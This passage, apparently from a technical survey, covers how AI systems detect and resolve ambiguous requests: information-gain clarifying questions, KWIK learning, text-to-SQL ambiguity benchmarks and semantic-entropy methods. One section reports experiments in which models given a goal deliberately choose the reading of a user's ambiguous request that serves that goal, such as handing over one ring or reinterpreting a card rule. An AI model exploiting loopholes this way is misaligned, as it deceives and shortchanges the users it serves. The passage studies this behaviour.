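| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
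| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The question is most valuable when the machine assigns B a probability of about 99%, even though the answer would then provide very little information. With a penalty of 0.5 for asking, the question is worthwhile whenever the probability of A is between 0.005 and 0.5, so the machine needs only a rough estimate of that probability to make the right choice here.

The question with the highest information gain can also be the wrong one to ask. Suppose that 41 of the 42 readings would delete the same old files in today's folder, and the last would delete the recent ones too. A question that splits the readings evenly yields the most information, but the useful question is the one that isolates the dangerous reading, even though it yields only 0.16 bits. The other 41 can stay unresolved for today because they would all delete the same files.

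### "Knows What It Knows"

Halving works when the machine can make up its own test cases. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied a learner that has to handle whatever cases it is given. The MIRI agenda later recommended their framework, KWIK, for ambiguous training data.

For each input, the learner must either give the right output or return ⊥ to ask for it, and one wrong output makes the whole run a failure. The number of ⊥s must stay within a fixed bound even if an adversary picks the inputs. The full definition allows small errors and a small chance of failure to accommodate noisy data, but neither allowance is necessary when the readings are exact and the answers are truthful.

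For a finite list of hypotheses, the simplest method is the file-by-file procedure already applied to the log command. The learner asks only when the hypotheses disagree, and after each answer it removes every hypothesis that gave a wrong output.

With *N* hypotheses, the method asks at most *N* − 1 questions, provided the true hypothesis is on the list. The learner asks only when at least two hypotheses give different outputs, so each answer lets it remove at least one. It never removes the true hypothesis, which always matches the answer. If the learner asks *N* − 1 questions, only the true hypothesis remains and there is nothing left to ask. The outputs the learner gives without asking are also correct, because all the remaining hypotheses, including the true one, give the same output.

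For the log command, *N* is 2 and the machine asks at most once. The administrator's answer about the first recent log settles how to treat all the others, in this folder and in later ones if the administrator still means the same thing. For 42 readings the bound is 41, the same as for eliminating readings one at a time, because an adversary can present files that each separate a single reading from the rest. If the machine made up its own scenarios, it could need 35 fewer questions in the worst case.

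Even the larger bound can mean far fewer questions than memorizing every case would take. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 10 patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorizes each outcome may have to ask about all of them. But there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so a learner that lists those pairs asks at most 89 times.

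For some kinds of rule, a learner that refuses to guess needs a very large number of questions. If the unknown rule requires some combination of *n* yes/no conditions, a learner that may guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner, which never guesses, may need a number of questions that grows like 2 to the power *n*/2, or about a million for 40 conditions. A machine that deletes files should still be reluctant to guess, so it may have to leave some files alone instead of asking about all of them.

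### When the intended reading is not on the list

Suppose A and B both measure a file's age from its creation. The administrator wants the age limit to cover logs and backups, but measures age from the last change. A log created 45 days ago and updated yesterday should stay. A and B both require its deletion, so the learner deletes it without asking.

Asking doesn't always expose the problem. When the machine asks about a log created last week, the administrator answers "keep". This rules out reading B and leaves A, which is also wrong, and the machine never asks again.

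If the only possible outputs are "delete" and "keep", the learner can't notice that the true reading is missing from its list, however long the list is. It asks only when some remaining readings require "delete" and others "keep", so any answer from the administrator matches at least one reading and the list never becomes empty. The list can become empty when there are three or more possible outputs. If the remaining readings would copy a file to server 1 or server 2 and the user answers "server 3", no reading is left, and the learner knows that its list was incomplete. Li and colleagues require the limit on questions to hold even when the true reading isn't on the list, but then nothing guarantees correct outputs. They left adapting KWIK to this case as an open problem.

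Letting the user answer "none of these" partly solves the problem. If the machine describes what each remaining reading would do and the user rejects them all, it can look for more readings or ask the user to rephrase the command. It has to offer this answer even when only one reading remains, because a KWIK learner would otherwise stop asking at that point. For the log command, the machine could list the files it is about to delete and wait for approval.

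The decision rule also shows when this extra step is worthwhile. If a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 100 and a confirmation as a loss of 0.5, confirming is worthwhile once the chance of a missing reading exceeds 0.5%. This assumes that the administrator would spot the mistake in the list, and people make errors in such checks.

### Agents that choose questions by information gain

A language model doesn't start with a complete list of possible readings, so an agent built on one has to estimate information gain from a sample. Kobalczyk and colleagues had the model generate candidate solutions and five candidate questions. For each question, they worked out which answer each solution implied, then chose the question whose answers divided the solutions most evenly.

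Kobalczyk and colleagues first tried this on a ten-question guessing game with 15 animals, using 20 candidate animals at each step. A score of 10 meant that the right animal was at the top of the model's final list of guesses, and 0 that it was missing. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the method scored 6.2, against 4.9 when the model simply wrote a question. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 6.8 and 5.5. In these tests, the method treated all the sampled animals as equally likely. When it used the model's own probabilities instead, GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell to 4.1, below the 4.9 it scored with no calculation. A model's probability estimates can evidently lead it to choose worse questions, just as they can lead it to choose wrongly between acting and asking.

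Their programming experiment is closer to listing the readings of a command. The candidates were programs, and each yes/no question was whether a test case, an input with its expected output, was correct. The researchers ran the programs to see which passed, so the predicted answers were exact. After four questions on problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 85.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs were correct, compared with 70.8% when the model chose the test cases unaided. The more capable GPT-4o-mini gained only two points there, but its score on the harder APPS problems rose from 62.9% to 75.3%. The reference solution answered every question, but a real user might not know the right output. The method also has no rule for when to stop asking.

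More recent work uses information gain to train the model, so less calculation is needed when it asks. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a request before and after a simulated clarification. It groups the answers by meaning, selects the question that most reduces the entropy of the groups, and uses that question as training data.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. The reward was the increase in the log-probability of the user's true goal after the user's reply. It was zero for not asking and could be negative for a distracting exchange. They tested the model on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service by an agent with software tools. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions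 per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was slightly lower than without questions, at 23.0%. The test had only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the improvement amounts to two or three extra tasks per agent in each domain.

Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions. Success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. They think the extra exchanges cluttered the conversation and distracted the agent. An ideal decision-maker would ignore a useless answer, but a language model has to read it along with the rest of the conversation.

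Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that rewarding informative questions doesn't teach a model when to ask. Their system, CIGAsk, gets one reward based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. Another reward depends on whether it was right to ask at all. On questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter version asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous ones and 26% of the clear ones. Without the reward for when to ask, those figures dropped to 17% and 4%.

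One test question asked for an operating loss carryforward without giving the year. A model that was only prompted asked for "more context", got the same question back and answered wrongly. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and found the right figure. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of CIGAsk's clarifying questions would be about requests that were already clear.

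Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared information gain and the decision rule most directly. They built two versions of REVOIR, one choosing questions by information gain and the other by the expected improvement in the answer, both with a penalty for long messages. On ambiguous factual questions, using Llama-3.1-8B, the decision-rule version reached a correctness score of 0.55 with 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked up to nine and stayed just below 0.54. Correctness was nearly the same, so the main benefit of the decision rule was fewer questions.

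In a household simulation, where an agent cooks for someone with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences after seeing examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users in both experiments, so the researchers assumed the penalties in the calculation rather than measuring anyone's patience.

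More reasoning didn't produce the same judgement. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. The model seems to have used the extra effort to compose an answer without checking whether it had understood the request.

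## Whether language models find all the readings

A grammar's list of readings is complete only for the words and rules its designers put in, so most recent systems use a language model to write the list. Researchers measure how many readings the model misses by giving it requests whose readings people have already worked out.

### How the tests score a list

One test request asks for "horror films and thriller films with a budget of 20 million". It has the same bracket problem as the log command. With the database simplified to a single table of films, the two readings look like this in SQL:

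```sql
-- The budget applies to both genres
SELECT title FROM films
WHERE (genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20000000;

-- The budget applies only to thrillers
SELECT title FROM films
WHERE genre = 'Horror' OR (genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20000000);
```

SQL applies AND before OR, so the brackets in the second query are optional. Forgetting the brackets in the first query turns it into the second.

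The tests use three measures. Recall is the share of the valid readings that the system found, and precision is the share of its answers that are valid. Full coverage is the share of ambiguous requests for which it found every valid reading. Suppose a system answers the film request with the first query above and two others that match neither reading. Its recall is 1/2, its precision is 1/3, and the request does not count toward full coverage.

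A system can score reasonably well on recall without ever detecting ambiguity. If every request has two readings and the system always finds exactly one, it would treat every request as clear. Its recall would be 50%, but its full coverage would be zero.

The test program decides whether two queries match by running both on a database and comparing the results. This avoids having to prove them equivalent, but a wrong query can return the right rows by chance, especially from a small table.

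### The preference for one reading

In 2023 Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested language models on AmP, their dataset of ambiguous sentences. The models captured the range of meanings poorly without deliberate instruction, but did well when the prompt contained examples of both meanings.

Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) studied ambiguous database questions in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*. Their test set, AmbiQT, has just over 3,000 questions, each with two valid queries. They created most of the ambiguities by giving a database two columns or tables with similar names. For example, "List the ids of all students" has two readings if the database stores both an admission number and a roll number. They asked ChatGPT for its five best queries for each question. Depending on the type of ambiguity, the five included at least one valid query for 53% to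 78% of questions, but included both for only 9% to 37%.

Other models produced their five queries by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers as the model writes. Most of the results were near-copies of the top answer. For a question about the names of high-school students, the database had both a full-name column and a given-name column. Three of one model's five queries used the given name and differed only slightly elsewhere, and the other two used columns that didn't exist. Keeping more partial answers generally made coverage worse, because it let the model produce more variants of its top reading.

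Bhaskar and colleagues got more varied queries with a method called LogicalBeam. It varies the number of tables a query joins and the number of columns it selects, then lets the model branch only where it has to write a table or column name. LogicalBeam put both valid queries in the top five for 25% to 59% of questions.

AmbiQT's altered databases are somewhat artificial, with duplicate columns that a careful designer would avoid. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) put the ambiguity in the questions instead. They generated 846 databases and had people write 1,277 ambiguous questions about them. Some concern scope, such as "What activities does each gym offer?", which could mean the classes that all gyms share or each gym's own list. Others concern attachment, like the film request. Saparina and Lapata call the rest vague, but these questions have two or three exact answers, unlike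 "Delete the old logs". For example, a question about who issued a certificate of deposit could mean the bank, the branch or both.

The best model tested, Llama 3 70B, found every reading for 1.9% of the ambiguous questions when prompted to list them all. GPT-4o did so for 0.4%, and for 4.5% when given one worked example. Llama was also very consistent on attachment questions. In 98% of the cases where it got at least one reading right, that reading applied the condition to both nouns. It would almost always apply the budget to both genres, and would presumably give reading A for the log command.

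Some of these failures have nothing to do with ambiguity. Llama's recall on clear questions was about 65%, so it often failed to write correct SQL even when the question had a single reading.

### A second model for the missing readings

In *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) accepted that a model will start with the readings it is most likely to produce, and trained another to look for the rest. In the first of two stages, a prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) lists the readings it can find, in English. An "infilling" model then receives the question, the database and this list, and either adds missing readings or replies that the list is complete. In the second stage, a larger model that specializes in code translates each reading into SQL.

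To train the infilling model, the researchers needed to know which readings the first model had missed. Comparing English sentences for meaning is hard, so they translated the first model's readings into SQL, ran the queries and compared the results with those of the known valid queries. A valid query without a match meant that the first model had missed a reading, and the researchers trained the infilling model to supply it.

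With training data from AmbiQT, infilling raised full coverage on that test set from 26.0% to 53.2%, but on AMBROSIA only from 16.9% to 18.8%. After retraining on AMBROSIA's own questions, the method reached 30.5% on 131 ambiguous questions held back for testing. A model trained to write the SQL directly reached 66.4% on the same 131 questions, but found both readings for only 10.2% of AmbiQT's questions. It had apparently learned what AMBROSIA's answers look like without learning to look for ambiguity in general.

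Translating the readings into SQL was a serious obstacle. When Saparina and Lapata gave the code model all of AMBROSIA's human-written readings, full coverage was still only 49.0%. A system can therefore describe a reading correctly but fail to translate it into a formal language.

Asking the first model to correct its own list, instead of using the infilling model, lowered full coverage on AMBROSIA from 16.9% to 5.9% because the first model removed valid readings. The infilling model can only add readings, so it keeps all the valid ones but also all the wrong ones.

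### Rewarding a model for the whole list

The same two researchers later trained a single model to do the whole job. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* presents their system, IntentRL, which is built on Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model first reasons about what the user could mean, then writes up to five readings, each with its own SQL query. It writes them one after another, so it can use the earlier readings when generating the next.

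IntentRL uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. For each training question, the model writes 16 responses, and a program compares the answers in each with the known valid ones. For each response, the program pairs the model's answers with valid answers, using each answer at most once, and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, *m*. Two SQL queries have similarity 1 if they return the same result and 0 otherwise. For answers in ordinary language, similarity depends on how many words they share.

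If 𝒜 is the set of valid answers and 𝒫 the set of answers the model gave, the reward is

- *m* / |𝒜| for an ambiguous question, which is recall
- *m* / |𝒫| for a clear question, which is precision

For the film request, a response with only one of the two valid queries scores 1/2. Repeating that query in another form adds nothing, because that valid answer already has a match. A response with both valid queries scores 1, even if it also includes a wrong one. On a clear question, the right query alone scores 1, but the right query with two wrong ones scores 1/3.

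The scoring program has a label for whether each training question is ambiguous, but the model has to infer this from the question and the database. If it treats an ambiguous question as clear, it loses the reward for the readings it left out. If it treats a clear question as ambiguous, the extra answers lower its score. But when a question is ambiguous, the scoring doesn't penalize the model for filling the list with wrong readings.

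The method needs only the valid answers for training, so nobody has to write out the readings in English. The mix of questions does matter, though. AMBROSIA has more than twice as many clear training questions as ambiguous ones, so the researchers repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this step, full coverage dropped from 74.1% to 9.2%, because the model learned that a single answer was usually enough.

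The limit of five is more than enough for AMBROSIA, where no question has more than three valid answers. It would be too low for a command with three prepositional phrases and 14 grammatical analyses if context didn't rule most of them out. In AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, about 7% of the questions have more than five readings, and one has 41. The researchers suggest that a clarifying question may work better than a list in such cases.

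These are the results on AMBROSIA's test questions, of which 131 are ambiguous and 309 clear:

| System | Full coverage | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted, high reasoning effort | 16.0% | 50.3% | 45.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 18.3% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| Two-stage method | 30.5% | 59.7% | 26.3% | Not given |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy correct answers | 58.8% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 74.7% |
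| IntentRL | 74.1% | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.7% |

Before training, the same small model had a full coverage of 3.8%, so training matters more than size here. More thinking time helped GPT-5.4 only a little, raising its full coverage from 8.4% at low effort to 16.0% at high effort. These results are for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, and models have improved quickly since then, so the prompting figures probably no longer show what the best models can do.

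IntentRL's lead over the prompted 235-billion-parameter model shrank from 56 points on AMBROSIA to 11 on AmbiQT, which IntentRL had not seen in training. On AmbiQT, IntentRL found both readings for 49.1% of the questions, compared with 38.2% for the prompted model and 30.0% for the two-stage method. The model that had learned to copy correct answers fell to 9.1%. IntentRL evidently learned something general about ambiguity, but practice with similar questions accounts for part of its score on AMBROSIA.

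Even on familiar questions, the list is far too incomplete to rely on when deleting files. If each valid reading is equally likely to be the one the user meant, a list with 82.4% recall omits the intended reading about one time in six. Under the losses assumed earlier for the log command, a final confirmation was worth requesting once the chance of a missing reading exceeded 0.5%.

### Readings that nobody could mean

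Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, found that false alarms were common despite a precision of 74.7% on clear questions. When they reran IntentRL on all 440 test questions, it wrote five queries every time, which gave about three different results on average. On 336 questions, it produced more different results than there were valid readings.

At most 131 of those 336 questions can be ambiguous, so IntentRL offered a second, different result for at least 205 of the 309 clear questions, or about two-thirds. A machine that treated a second result as a warning would have stopped each time. The precision score makes IntentRL look better, probably because it gives partial credit to a wrong result that overlaps with the right one. In ordinary conversation, the precision score also shows the problem, at only 40.7% on clear questions about a passage of text.

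IntentRL argues that when safety matters, listing too many readings is better than silently committing to the wrong one. This is reasonable for a single dangerous command. But if most warnings are false, people will start dismissing them, including the one about the recent logs.

Yin and colleagues built AIR, a system that needs no special training. It first prompts a language model for the most likely reading. A second prompt includes that reading and requests a different one that the wording fully supports. AIR repeats the second prompt with every reading found so far, until the model finds no more or the total reaches five. It then turns each reading into SQL, runs the queries and drops any reading whose result duplicates another's.

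Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, AIR produced extra results on 145 of the 440 questions, fewer than half as many questions as IntentRL did. It returned exactly the valid set of results for 216 questions, compared with 89 for IntentRL. But across clear and ambiguous questions, AIR found every valid result less often than IntentRL, 75.8% of the time compared with 82.3%. Simply asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for several readings found every valid result 59.0% of the time, so showing the model a reading and demanding a different one helps.

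The order changed when the models could see only the names of tables and columns, not the data. AIR then found every valid result for 70.1% of questions and IntentRL for 66.4%. This matters to a company that doesn't want to send customer records to an outside model. AIR still runs the queries on the full database and takes about 40 seconds per question.

One of AIR's false alarms came from a request much like the film example, for "all horror films and also list thriller films with a budget of 20 million". The words "and also list" separate the two genres, so AMBROSIA counts only the reading in which the budget applies just to thrillers. AIR added the reading in which it applies to both. A user might forgive an unnecessary question about the budget more easily than the reading AIR missed in a request about the experience needed for a job. The database had separate columns for minimum and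 preferred years, and AIR returned only the minimum.

AIR also treats two readings as the same if they return the same result today. That is enough for a question answered once, but not for a command that will run again next month.

### Asking the same model again

If a model were unsure between two readings of a question, both should appear when it answers the question several times. The researchers tested this with the untrained Qwen3 4B on AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. They asked it for one SQL query, without mentioning ambiguity, and collected up to ten independent answers.

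In the SQL test, full coverage was 0.0% whether the model gave one answer, five or ten, and recall rose only from 21.2% to 24.2%. Ten answers helped slightly more on questions about passages of text, where full coverage rose from 10.6% to 18.7%. In the SQL test the model kept returning to the same reading, a failure called semantic collapse, which also occurs when models write ordinary programs. Ten identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a command is clear.

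This result comes from one small model at its standard settings, and a more elaborate search might find more readings. But it is consistent with the earlier failures of beam search on AmbiQT and AMBROSIA. When a model generates each answer independently, nothing keeps it from repeating a reading, whereas IntentRL and AIR both take the earlier readings into account.

Open-ended clarifying questions didn't solve the problem either, though they worked much better when the model started with a good list of readings. In another experiment, Qwen3 4B asked a question, a larger model played users with different intentions, and Qwen3 4B wrote a query for each reply. Without a list, this recovered every reading for 8.4% of the ambiguous questions. The figure rose to 59.5% when Qwen3 4B first received IntentRL's list, but fell to 6.1% when it used its own poor list.

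### When the description and the query disagree

A list is useful to a person only if each description matches the query beside it. In a small study of IntentRL, three people judged each of 92 descriptions from 30 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, and 91.7% of their judgements were that the description matched its query. Mismatches can be hard to see, as in IntentRL's response to the film request.

It listed five readings. One was for films that belong to both genres at once, but its query could never return anything because it required a single genre entry to have two values. Two others correctly applied the budget to both genres. The remaining two left out the brackets, so their queries returned every horror film whatever its budget. But one of these was described as "films that are either horror or thriller and have a budget of 20 million". A person who chose it would expect the budget to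 cover both genres, but the query applied it only to thrillers.

None of the five descriptions clearly included the reading in which the budget applies only to thrillers. In its reasoning, the model had applied the budget to both. It seems to have produced the second valid query by accidentally leaving out a pair of brackets, yet a test that compares results would give it full credit for finding both readings.

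This is one example, and most descriptions are probably sound, given the 91.7% figure. But full coverage only measures whether the right query is somewhere in the list, and a user needs more than that to choose it. One safeguard is to run each query and show its result next to the description, as AIR does. Someone who can't read SQL would then see the effect of the missing brackets in a page of horror films with budgets of every size.

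### Models that choose the reading they prefer

The models discussed so far missed readings by mistake. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested what happens when a model has a reason to prefer one reading. They gave each model a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, and also told it to comply with the user. The user then made an ambiguous request whose obvious reading conflicted with the goal.

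In the first experiment, the model had a supply of some object, such as gold rings, and the goal of keeping as many as possible. The user asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. It gave about as little when it had 10,000 objects as when it had 10, and the object's price made no difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally gave more than one. When the researchers separately asked what the user wanted, all four models answered more than one, so Llama and Gemini had not simply misunderstood the word.

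The second experiment used brackets. In a card game, a card that is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H earns 10 points, and any other card earns 90. The player draws a black heart with an H on it.

- (diamond AND white) OR H: the card earns 10 points
- diamond AND (white OR H): the card earns 90 points

Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with the first reading and arrived at 10 points. It then referred back to its goal of getting as many points as possible, wrote out both readings and argued for the second.

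A model might choose the second reading only because it always brackets rules that way, so Choi and colleagues also ran each example with the two payoffs swapped. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the reading with the lower payoff and 100 means always choosing the higher, a model with a fixed habit would average 50. The larger Qwen models and the commercial models scored above 50, so they were changing their reading to suit the payoff at least some of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, but still far below 100. Models trained to reason at length, based on DeepSeek R1, did not show this behaviour.

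A similar test with tax rules is harder to interpret. The models tended to choose the reading with the lower tax, but many also predicted that the government would prefer the lower rate, some on the grounds that high rates reduce revenue. Those models may not have identified any conflict between their goal and the government's.

The researchers supplied the goals, so these experiments don't show that models develop such goals unprompted. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each had only one turn, so the user had no chance to complain. But in practice, an operator's instructions can easily conflict with a user's request. For example, a shop might tell its assistant to keep refunds low, and a customer might ask for "a refund on the shoes and the bag that arrived damaged".

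None of the models had to write a list for the user to choose from. If one did, it could use the same ability to leave out the reading that conflicted with its goal. The user would then see a single reading, as with a clear request, and would not be asked a question. The model's written reasoning might reveal what it had done, as Claude's did in the card game, but Choi and colleagues warn that such text may not faithfully describe how a model reached its answer.

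An assistant with a stake in the result should therefore not be the only source of the list. A separate model could write it from the user's words and the relevant data, without seeing the operator's goals. When the ambiguity is in how the words group together, a parser is better still, because it returns both readings of the card rule whatever the payoffs are. But it won't produce both the minimum and preferred readings of years of "experience" unless someone has added both meanings to its dictionary, so finding readings of that kind still depends on a model that has looked at the database.

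## Whether the number of distinct programs reveals an ambiguous request

A machine can detect signs of ambiguity without asking a model to list the possible readings. It has the model write a program for the same request several times and checks whether the programs behave alike. If the request has one clear meaning, they should all do the same thing, so differences in behaviour suggest that the wording left a choice open. The method needs no grammar or labelled examples, but it does need a model that sometimes follows one reading and sometimes another. The small Qwen model in the last section rarely did that with database questions.

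### Counting the senses of words

Software engineers wanted a warning like this long before language models could write programs, because the contract for a new system often rests on requirements in ordinary language. Ceccato, Kiyavitskaya and colleagues, in *Ambiguity Identification and Measurement in Natural Language Texts*, describe an index by Mich and Garigliano that counts a word's meanings and its possible grammatical roles, such as noun and verb. They extended the count of meanings to whole sentences. If word *j* has *n*ⱼ senses in a dictionary, one of their scores for a sentence is

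log₂(*n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*_N).

In WordNet, "blue" has 8 senses and "ball" has 12, so together they add log₂(8 × 12), or about 6.6, to the score of any sentence that contains both. They add the same amount for the robot in the earlier example, even though only one combination remained after it checked its memory.

A 19-word sentence from the requirements for a library system scored 33.0, which means more than eight billion combinations of senses. In the two documents that Ceccato and colleagues tested, sentences' scores correlated with their word counts at 0.92 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A tool that highlights high-scoring sentences would therefore mostly highlight long ones. The score also doesn't account for how words group together, so it can't detect the problem with the log command. Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues (2008), in *Requirements for tools for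 ambiguity identification and measurement*, proposed a second tool to show the user where the ambiguity is, but they tested only a manual mock-up.

### From ten programs to one number

Programs are easier to compare than meanings because a machine can run them. Suppose a model writes ten scripts for "Delete the logs and backups older than 30 days". The machine runs each script on copies of the same test folders and records which files remain. Two scripts belong to the same semantic cluster if they leave the same files in every folder. Five scripts might apply the age limit to logs and backups, three might apply it only to backups, and two might apply it to both but measure age from the last change.

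The clusters depend on the test folders. If every log in them is old, the first two groups delete the same files and merge into one cluster, so at least one folder must contain a recent log. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) compares programs by their results on shared inputs, which only approximates true equivalence. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also counts a crash as a result and labels it with the type of error, so programs that fail in different ways end up in different clusters.

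The simplest warning that a request may be ambiguous is more than one cluster of programs. Semantic entropy also accounts for the clusters' sizes. It has the same formula as the entropy used earlier for choosing questions, but *p*ᵢ is now the share of programs in cluster *i*.

For clusters of 5, 3 and 2 programs, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the terms −*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ add up to 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits. The maximum for three clusters is 1.585 bits, when all three are the same size. Nine programs that agree and one that differs give 0.469 bits, and ten that agree give zero.

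Entropy measures how evenly the programs are spread, but not how much their differences matter. A script that deletes one extra file adds as much to entropy as a script that deletes 50 extra files. *Using Semantic Distance* tries to correct this by including the distance between clusters in the score.

Writing ten programs to check one request is slow, so *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tests small classifiers, called probes, trained to predict from a model's internal state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. One version makes the prediction before the model has written anything. However, the training labels come from clustering, so if the model always makes the same choice on an ambiguous request, the probe learns to classify that request as clear.

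### Asking about the difference

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) turned the cluster count into a complete procedure. A language model first writes some test inputs, including awkward ones, and an ordinary program makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model then writes several solutions. If they all give the same outputs, ClarifyGPT returns one of them. If not, it shows the model one solution from each cluster and asks it to identify what in the request could have caused the difference and write questions about it. ClarifyGPT adds the answers to the end of the request, and the model writes the final program.

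For example, "Write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't specify ascending or descending order. If the solutions include both, the difference between them shows which question to ask.

The main test used MBPP-sanitized, a set of 427 short Python exercises. With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of them and wrote an average of 2.85 questions for each, or about 400 in total. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions, with three people assigned to each exercise. The share of exercises that GPT-4 solved on its first attempt rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, a gain of about 42 exercises.

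The participants could see test cases with the expected outputs while they answered. Real users usually know what they want, but few could state the right output for every awkward input, so the gain is probably somewhat larger than it would be in ordinary use. The success rate still rose from 51.52% to 60.19% on a version of the benchmark with about 100 tests per exercise, so the gain didn't come only from participants passing on the test answers.

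Asking about only the flagged requests also seems to work better than asking about all of them. When a language model simulated the user, ClarifyGPT reached 78.69% on MBPP-sanitized, compared with 73.77% for GPT-Engineer, which asks about every request. These scores measure whether the final program is correct, but they don't show how many of the 140 flagged exercises were ambiguous or how many of the other 287 were.

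### Rewriting the request to shrink the spread

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a system that rewrites a request, without asking anyone, until the programs generated from it behave the same way and pass any worked examples in the request. SpecFix starts with 20 programs, clustered by behaviour. If at least one cluster passes all the examples, it selects the largest such cluster and rejects the others. If none passes, it repairs a program from the largest cluster until the examples work. The model then compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes a small change to the request's wording so that it allows only the selected behaviour.

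In one request, the program had to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", with no word connecting the two steps. Of the programs that the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote, 90% swapped the case of the consonants only. The other 10% swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels. The example in the request showed that the user wanted this second reading, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong one. After SpecFix added the word "Additionally" between the steps, every program was correct.

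On average across three models and two benchmarks, SpecFix changed about 24% of the requests. For those requests, the share of correct programs rose from about 46% to 61%. Of the 120 MBPP+ requests that SpecFix rewrote using GPT-4o, 28 to 37 improved in each of three runs, but 16 to 18 got worse. When simply asked to find and fix ambiguous requests, GPT-4o rewrote 83% of the MBPP+ requests and then solved slightly fewer than before.

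The improvement came mostly from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the full version of SpecFix produced a relative gain of 6.8%. The gain was 4.2% when SpecFix was set only to match the examples, and 0.9% when it was set only to reduce semantic entropy. This makes sense because lower entropy alone just means that more of the model's programs follow the reading that was already most common.

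For a command that deletes files, such a rewrite could do harm. SpecFix could turn the log command into "Delete the logs older than 30 days and the backups older than 30 days", which produces a single cluster of programs and an entropy of zero. If the administrator meant the other reading, the rewritten command would be wrong, and its entropy would no longer reveal the ambiguity. Users rarely attach a worked example to a command, so SpecFix would usually have no other evidence of which reading they meant.

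Jia and colleagues also found a more serious problem, which is that a model's programs can all follow the same wrong reading. A request to delete "repeating" connections in a network could mean deleting every copy of a repeated connection or keeping the first. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept the first copy, although the example in the request required deleting every copy. The entropy was therefore zero, and SpecFix detected the mistake only because it could run the example.

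### When every program makes the same choice

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often this happens. One of its examples is an MBPP exercise to find the maximum value in a list containing integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal. The exercise's tests require the largest integer, but the description doesn't mention that restriction.

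Semantic collapse of this sort is harmless if all the programs follow the reading the user meant. Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental when all the programs behave alike and none is correct. Someone who sees only the programs can't tell whether the collapse is harmless or detrimental.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three benchmarks, using both the original wording and versions that other researchers had deliberately made unclear. Of the three unclear versions of MBPP, one made each description ambiguous, another left out a requirement, and the third added a contradiction. The original tests still defined the right answer.

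The altered descriptions made the programs more varied on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that a random test input would distinguish two random programs was 2.79 times as high as with the original descriptions. But the requests that matter most are those that still produce a single cluster. With ten samples, between 50% and 73% of the altered MBPP tasks did so, depending on the model and the type of alteration. Between 23% and 55% of the altered tasks produced a single cluster that was wrong, compared with 10% to 16% of the tasks in their original wording.

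Some of these wrong answers are understandable. If a description contradicts itself, a program can follow one half and still fail tests based on the other. A person couldn't work out the original intention from the text either, but could notice the contradiction and ask. A procedure that asks only when the programs disagree would return the result without asking if they all followed the same half.

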